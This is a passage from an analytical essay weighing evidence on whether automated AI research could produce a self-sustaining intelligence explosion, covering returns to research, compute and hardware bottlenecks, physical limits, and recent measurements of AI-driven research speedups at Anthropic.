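| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the exception, for the open-source chess program Stockfish, has by far the best data. Stockfish's contributors test proposed changes on a shared network and publish the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues used this number as the research input. For the output, they took 255 measurements of the program's strength and converted each rating gain into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect.

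The chess data also show that a simpler method can greatly overestimate the ratio. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. This shortcut works only if both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth. The ratio of 5 for Moore's law comes from essentially the same shortcut, so it could also be much too high.

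For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress each, an average over the whole period, which they compared with the number of people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions, which gave the ratio an even chance of being above or below 1. SAT solvers are the only case whose range lies entirely above 1, and even their rate of progress is a rough guess, based on the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a remark in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

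Counting authors is also a problem because nobody knows which ones to include. The number of specialists in a new field can grow very quickly from a small base, which makes research look less productive. If ideas from older fields contributed much of the progress, a broader count would give a higher estimate of research productivity.

Critics face the same difficulty with the estimate for the American economy. Erdil and colleagues found that the number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen together so smoothly that 66 years of data were about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. They could not rule out that the number of researchers, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. The ratio of 0.3 is therefore reliable only if one assumes that the number of researchers did affect productivity.

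*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a ratio of 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the fishing-out term, which is more than enough to put the true ratio above or below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists another analysis, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), with the work of Erdil and colleagues as evidence that past software progress would not sustain an acceleration without additional feedback loops. This is consistent with a ratio above 1, though it can seem to contradict these figures. It describes a research staff of fixed size, for which any β above zero is enough to slow growth. The ratio matters only once better software adds to the staff.

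The most recent estimates that focus on AI, also made in 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. That is a fair reading of the central estimates, but two of the three 90 percent ranges extend well below 1, and one goes down to 0.38.

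Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that with these values, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 17 months if nothing else held it back. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones introduced λ to allow for the effort researchers waste by duplicating one another's work.

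Better statistics might not solve this problem, because when the number of researchers and the efficiency of software both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not each value. Halving both values would leave the ratio at about 1.4 and fit such data equally well, but the tenfold speedup would then take about 32 months. Past data may therefore eventually show whether AI research is above the threshold without showing much about how fast it would accelerate.

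### What the estimates leave out

The equation L = CA, which converts better software into more researchers, depends on how efficiently AI runs once developers have trained it. The existing estimates for AI measure how efficiently developers can train it, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Chan and colleagues get around this by assuming that more efficient training leads to more capable systems, and that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable".

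The estimates could also be too high because computing power grew enormously over the same years. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. If growth in computing power made such gains possible, the estimates overstate how much research alone contributed. The ratio would then be lower in a runaway driven by software alone, in which the supply of chips barely grows.

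Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use. They also treat AI progress as equivalent to adding researchers, when a field might gain more from one brilliant researcher than from a huge number of mediocre ones. If AI systems become better thinkers as well as cheaper to run, research could speed up more than the equation implies.

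Recent data from AI companies do not settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues show that if growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the estimates of yearly progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold, for the main training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. Leading companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, and their stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If overall research effort triples every year, the ratio could be anything from 0.4 to 2.1. Companies have published nothing on how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers, the input that matters most for self-improvement. A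 rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which also allows for how much AI currently helps with research, puts the whole feedback loop below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

### How long the returns must last

Thorstad argues that machines cannot escape diminishing returns, because fishing-out is a feature of problems and not of the people or machines that work on them. This is mostly right, though Thorstad allows one exception. Human researchers must learn more and more before reaching the frontier of their field, and machines are very good at absorbing knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors are getting older when they file their first patent and that research teams are getting larger. If the burden of learning explains much of the fall in research productivity, β could be lower for machines than for people.

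But λ could also be lower for machines, since a million copies of the same model might well have the same ideas and blind spots. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Nobody has measured λ for an expansion of that size, and economists have tested these equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

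The weakness in Thorstad's argument is that it deals almost entirely with β. He warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but the number of machine researchers also compounds. Under Moore's law, an extra 14 percent of effort per doubling compounded to a factor of 18, while the improvement in chips compounded to a factor of three million. The outcome depends on which grows faster, and so on whether λ is greater than β.

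Walsh and Yampolskiy argue about diminishing returns without either number. If β is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, Jones's equation produces shrinking gains with no upper limit, as in Yampolskiy's harmonic series. Technology then rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 in equal periods, gains of 100, 50 and 33 percent. The equation cannot produce Walsh's series of halving gains, in which the total never more than doubles, because in it ideas getting harder to find slows progress but never stops it. Walsh also needs a level beyond which no improvement is possible, and he does not show that AI is close to one.

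Yampolskiy's series doesn't describe self-improving AI either, because it leaves out the new researchers. If λ is also 1 and machines do the research, the gains stop shrinking and growth becomes exponential, exactly on the threshold. Yampolskiy suggests that an improving system might make increasingly valuable discoveries, and concludes that non-diminishing returns are just as possible, but he offers no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely. In an earlier paper, he expected valuable improvements to become rarer and smaller after the easy ones were gone.

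The argument for an intelligence explosion requires returns to stay high over many orders of magnitude of progress, but not forever. Chan and colleagues accept that λ/β must eventually fall below 1, because software will approach its computational and physical limits, but they say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

With their average values for λ and β, software would have to become about 360 times as efficient for progress to become ten times as fast, and about 130,000 times as efficient for progress to become a hundred times as fast. The doubling time that Erdil and colleagues use for computer vision implies a gain of about 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2022, which is more than the first requirement but less than the second.

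That precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single average for the decade cannot show whether the ratio was already falling by 2022. Some parts of AI software are also much closer to their limits than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel is already 50 percent efficient, neither human nor machine researchers can more than double its efficiency.

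## Experiments, chips, energy and physical limits

Even if machine researchers multiply faster than ideas get harder to find, research still requires experiments, which take chips, electricity and time. In the equation L = CA, computing power is used only to run the AI researchers, which would be realistic only if they could make all their discoveries by thinking.

Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of the work in a process becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, then:

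speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of those days thinking and programming, and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 11 days, and even if AI does them a million times as fast, it still takes about 10.

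Thorstad concludes that a fast and sustained intelligence explosion would have to overcome every major bottleneck. This holds for any step that nobody can shorten, skip or replace, but the ten days of waiting in this example are partly a choice. Researchers with more time to think might plan smaller experiments, stop failing ones early or find that some are unnecessary. The slowest-step argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that nothing else can replace the slow step.

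### Whether thinking can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Extra bakers cannot make up for missing flour, so the elasticity between bakers and flour is close to zero. Two brands of flour can replace each other almost completely, so their elasticity is very high. If the elasticity is below 1 and one input stays fixed, output has a ceiling, however much of the other input a company adds.

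Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies advanced AI, applies a standard economic formula to AI research:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research effort, and both start at 1. ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. In the table, computing power stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as research effort grows, and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

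| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the research effort | Ceiling on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | About 1,000 |
| 1.00 | 32 | None |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labor and machinery in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that the figure applies. Economists usually measure the elasticity where the ratio of labor to machinery varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by many thousands. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run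 ones, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize their work around whatever is plentiful.

The ceiling also depends on the weights of one half in the formula, which assume that computing power and research effort matter equally at the start. With an elasticity of 0.71, giving computing power a weight of 80 percent lowers the ceiling from 6 to less than 2, while a weight of 20 percent raises it to 56. So even with a reliable figure for the elasticity, we would not know how fast research could go without also knowing the weights.

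Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI companies. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. The elasticity is above 1 if companies responded by increasing their computing power per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative price.

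Their first version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can readily replace computing power. The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power, because it assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with a company's largest models. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true figure is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

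The two versions give different results because prices moved in opposite directions. A calculation got cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment got more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies meanwhile spent a rising share of their research budgets on computing. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of something else, but if its price is rising, they probably can't do without it.

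If the elasticity is above 1, runaway growth requires λ to exceed β, as in the previous section. If it is below 1, growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves, no matter how many researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Their data are too weak to decide the matter. They had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was one third of what went into training, at every company and in every year, based only on a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it keeps constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. The first version is also fragile, because calculating the price of computing differently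 lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

### Efficiency and capability

Computing power limits how many AI researchers can run, as well as how many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses on the researchers and objects that under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

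Tadepalli therefore divides progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Runaway growth needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still hold research back. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to divide the same chips among them.

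This model also shows how much substitution can soften the slowest-step argument. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks with unlimited efficiency, and people put all their effort into the rest. Research output can then rise by a factor of at most:

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and no task can replace another, σ is 0 and the limit is ten, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is instead 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370. The human tasks still limit research, but far less, because researchers can partly compensate for doing less of them by doing more of the others.

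Tadepalli calculates a return for each part. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the return on capability is the number of times the human limit doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1, so a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other.

AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives a return on efficiency of 1.07. To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the time skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks. If research tasks vary in length as these do, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that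 came from larger computers, Tadepalli estimates this return at 3.45.

Efficiency is therefore the likelier bottleneck, though it still narrowly clears the threshold. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli rightly warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it mostly reflects how wide the ranges are. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, an important omission that makes an explosion look more likely. However, it understates the gains if AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, because it counts this only as doing an existing task more cheaply.

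### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given capability, so the number of experiments would also grow during an intelligence explosion. A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. But over the past decade, those models have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before, yet AI software has kept improving.

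This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments, but it does not show how small the experiments can get. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a gain of about 7,000-fold in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model. Researchers can easily miss the benefit of such a change in a small experiment, unless they test several sizes and correctly predict how the trend will continue.

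Choosing better experiments also saves computing power. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from programming. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments in every case. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.2 to 4.4). The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

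Models have recently become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their best results have not been improving any faster. Relative to the experts' results, the scores of the models' final solutions have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to score. Their results show that AI can save computing power on small experiments of this kind, which Forethought's argument depends on, but there may be less to save on an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

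Forethought puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40 percent, allowing for limits on computing power. It defines such an explosion as AI progress, made in less than a year and with no new hardware, equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training. The estimate depends heavily on judgment. Forethought dismisses most economists' figures for the elasticity because they imply a low ceiling on the speed of AI research, and after talking to AI researchers it considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible. Those researchers may be right, but nobody has observed research done with vastly more thinking and the same number of chips.

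### Friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI self-improvement to lose much of its force with each cycle. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that models have become central to building their successors and predicts rapid progress, but expects it to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He gives three reasons.

First, AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers balance many goals at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Second, extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher who runs three or four agents gains a great deal, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies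 of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Third, companies must decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and Lambert expects people to keep making those decisions.

The second reason is a practical case of λ being low, and it is the most persuasive of the three. But the example of 300 tasks a day shows a limit on human managers. Lambert thinks AI managers will soon run into the same limit but offers no evidence for this. Later results from Jaffe and Sherburn also weaken the idea that research judgment will remain a human specialty, although each of their tasks had a single score and so did not test the balancing of goals that Lambert has in mind. Lambert himself regards the third reason as a minor source of friction. It would last only as long as companies wanted people to approve the spending.

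None of this implies linear progress. Constant friction would slow the loop without changing the shape of the curve. Exponential growth would become linear only if friction increased as AI improved. Lambert argues that building models keeps getting more complex, which is a version of Allen's complexity brake.

### Training runs, data, factories and power

Some inputs take months or years to expand, however many ideas researchers have. The times in the table are typical recent ones, not minimums.

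| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Several weeks to several months |
| Making an advanced chip from a blank silicon wafer | Three months or more |
| Building a large data center | One to three years |
| Connecting a large new site to the power grid | Two to seven years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | Two to five years |
| Developing a new kind of lithography | Decades |

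Training time matters most for a software-only explosion, since it helps set the generation time discussed earlier. In 2024 Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, equivalent to nearly three months on 16,000 chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats long training runs as one of two major obstacles to an explosion, along with fixed computing power, but finds plausible ways around both, including more efficient software. However, a company could use a tenfold gain in training efficiency to train an equally capable model in nine days instead of three months, or to train a better model in the same three months, but not both.

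Data may be a less serious limit than many people expected. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the public internet holds perhaps a few hundred trillion that are worth using. A company relying only on human text would run out after about one more tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but also cite an argument that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same data. Models can also generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, but they cannot generate data that must come from physical experiments.

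Hardware is much slower. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Such factories cost tens of billions of dollars. They depend on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs roughly $200 million or more, and ASML delivers only a few dozen a year. The technology took about three decades to get from the first experiments to mass production. AI could help design better chips and machines within days, but someone would still have to build, install and adjust them.

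Electricity is another constraint. The largest AI data centers now need a gigawatt or more, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. New power lines and plants require permits, transformers and turbines, which can take years to get. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms have historically improved alongside growth in computing power, which shortages of electricity and capital may slow.

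Companies can shorten some of these delays by paying more. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months, far less than the usual construction time. It used gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. But xAI bought chips and turbines that other companies had already made. A single buyer can get equipment sooner this way, while the industry as a whole can expand only as fast as factories produce it.

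Thorstad argues that nobody can plausibly make mining, construction, equipment and power generation all thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against a sudden explosion that includes hardware, but a weaker one against an explosion in software, which could begin with the millions of AI chips that already exist. In the software case, the slow inputs matter mainly because they keep computing power nearly fixed, which again raises the question of whether better thinking can replace computing power.

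### How far away the physical limits are

Physics sets limits that no amount of money can remove. For example, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Recent AI chips use roughly 5 × 10^−13 joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, more than 100 million times as much. Each operation involves many bits, but even if it has to erase a thousand of them, the chips use more than 100,000 times the minimum. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less than the minimum.

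Engineers do not know how to get close to this limit. Today's chips spend much of their energy moving data around, and they need signals far stronger than thermal noise to work reliably. Heat is a more immediate problem. A leading AI chip gives off roughly ten times as much heat per square centimeter as a kitchen hot plate, so packing in more transistors helps only if each uses less energy or the cooling improves.

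Size will eventually matter too, but transistors are not as close to atomic dimensions as critics sometimes suggest. In chips made with the "5-nanometer" process, neighboring transistors are about 50 nanometers apart, and the name is just a label for a generation of technology. Thorstad seems to have taken it literally when he writes that the best circuits use transistors only ten times as wide as a typical atom. Some parts of a transistor really are only a few dozen atoms thick, though, and chip makers are already stacking components to get around the lack of space.

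Walsh also mentions the speed of light, which limits how quickly the parts of a machine can communicate. Light travels 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a processor that performs several billion steps a second cannot fetch data from distant memory at every step. This delay already constrains engineers who link thousands of chips. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 meters a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human brain. The speed of light still allows for very large minds, because light travels 450 kilometers in that time.

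The total supply of energy is also far from a limit, since the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times as much power as people now use. Combined with possible improvements in chips, this leaves room for computing power to grow at least a hundred-million-fold. Self-improvement certainly has a ceiling, but as Ord points out, it may be too high to matter for most of the process. The known limits of physics are therefore poor evidence against the millionfold expansion that Kurzweil expects by 2045, and the time it takes to build factories and power stations is much better evidence.

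Walsh suggests that intelligence itself may have an undiscovered limit. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and this correlation implies that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Perhaps something similar limits how well the parts of any complex mind can work together. Walsh admits that there is no reason to think people are near such a limit, but sees little reason to think it lies far above them. Machines already outdo most experts at some kinds of mathematics, which makes a limit just above the human level less likely, at least for that kind of thinking.

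### Problems that stay hard

Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem requires. Intelligence cannot change how hard a problem is. If each extra item doubles the number of steps, a computer a million times as fast can handle only twenty more items in the same time. Some problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve them at any speed.

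Walsh concedes that these results mostly concern worst cases, and that AI often finds good answers to problems that nobody can solve perfectly. People also built today's AI without a general solution to any of these problems. The argument therefore shows that a superintelligent machine would not be all-powerful, but gives little reason to think that the machine could not design better AI.

People can also be wrong about how hard a problem is. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. For decades, researchers found only slight improvements, and many assumed that nobody could lower the exponent of 2. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard.

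In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) proved the assumption false with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that the computer skips steps that contribute only to unwanted parts of the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar ideas with other matrix methods and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and Claude checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Because other researchers had already shown how dozens of problems are related, the algorithm led to faster methods for many of them.

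The new exponent for 3SUM is 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, the number of steps falls by a factor of 1,000,000,000^0.0008, or about 1.017, which is a reduction of less than 2 percent. This estimate ignores the constants, which are fixed multipliers that the exponent leaves out. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them enormous, so the old method would still be faster on any real list. Even without the constants, the new algorithm would halve the number of steps only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

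They expect that researchers can improve the exponent further, and a first proof is often far from the best possible result. After this discovery, critics cannot safely treat a barrier as permanent just because human experts have failed to break it for decades. Advocates still need to show that breaking one makes anything noticeably faster, including the research that leads to the next AI system. The new algorithm also does not help with CNF-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. In the general case, every known method for solving it still takes close to 2^n steps for n variables.

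## How strong the feedback loop in AI research is now

Duplicated effort, harder problems and a shortage of chips all weaken the loop, but separate estimates of their effects are hard to combine. AI now does enough of the work at the companies that build it that researchers can try to measure the whole loop. Cunningham and eight other economists ask how much a gain in AI capability speeds up the research that produces the next gain.

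They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any help AI gives in building AI, and others only for AI development without people. They look instead for what amounts to a runaway, a "self-sustaining acceleration" in which progress keeps speeding up while the supply of people and chips stays the same.

### From algorithms to capability and back

In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Three elasticities describe the process:

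- a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and AI gives no extra help. In Jones's equation it is 1 − β, so it is lower when ideas get harder to find.
- b is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when AI becomes 1 percent more capable.
- c is the percentage change in capability when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

To get the strength of the route through AI, one multiplies its two links, b and c. If 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent, the route has a strength of 0.6. Growth runs away if:

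a + b × c > 1

With a at 0.2, the total in this example is 0.8, and progress would slow down unless companies kept adding people and chips.

Bottlenecks mostly affect b. If experiments have to wait for chips, smarter AI speeds up discovery by less. The total can therefore rise above 1 for a while and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI can improve only some steps in training a model. As in Amdahl's law, the other steps would soon make up most of the cost.

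### The calibration

Nobody has measured b directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearrange the condition into three factors for which some data exist:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation. They then fill in the numbers in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples every year, and so do the staff and chips that companies use for research. Equal growth rates give a return of 1.
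2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of the computing power used for training has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same. On the logarithmic scale the formula needs, the third factor is 6.5.
3. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

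Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent per point would have compounded to a roughly tenfold gain. This puts the loop's strength at a little under 0.6.

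Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes the staff's own work, which is only part of what research needs. But the 9 percent figure is an average over a period that began when AI was almost useless for research, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

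The return to research is just as uncertain. If algorithmic progress is 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 42 percent per point. If progress is tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. The return may also have fallen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is achieving less.

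The calibration is a weak argument that the loop is below the threshold, and changing just one input would be enough to reverse the result. Two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much faster researchers work

The effect of AI capability on research effort is the hardest factor to estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025. The essay adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

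METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time programming and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest economic model output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved time to other tasks, so AI must have sped up programming enormously to produce that much code in the remaining hours. If it is a good substitute, they must have spent nearly all their time programming, so the same amount of code implies a smaller speedup per hour. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

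The calculation also bears on the slowest-step argument. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of researchers' time, even instant programming could only double the output of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Unless much of the new code is padding, researchers have evidently found uses for far more code without a matching increase in their other work.

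Some of the increase in code probably comes from writing more code for the same task. In a trial in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, although this estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for this reduces the gain in researchers' output to a factor of about two. People also write programs they wouldn't have written before, such as a tool for drawing a project's schedule. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

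Research speeds up less than researchers' productivity rises, because it also needs computing power. Kwa takes weights of 55 percent for labor and 45 percent for computing power from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With these weights, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

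Survey estimates vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. On one wording of the question, their estimates rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026. An increase is believable, but its size is doubtful because programmers in a 2025 METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

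The fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff has the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the plainest reading is that AI helps as much as if every employee did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely. METR (2026) had also found an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be poor evidence, partly because it was so small.

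### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed attempt by outsiders to find out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

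They saw scores for models that Anthropic was using internally but had not released. These scores matter because such models can speed up research months before the public hears of them. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
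| Same models, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The 95 percent range makes the main result look firmer than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The second row of the table uses a different assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's staff did not all agree on the overall judgment, which applies only to clearly specified tasks.

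METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

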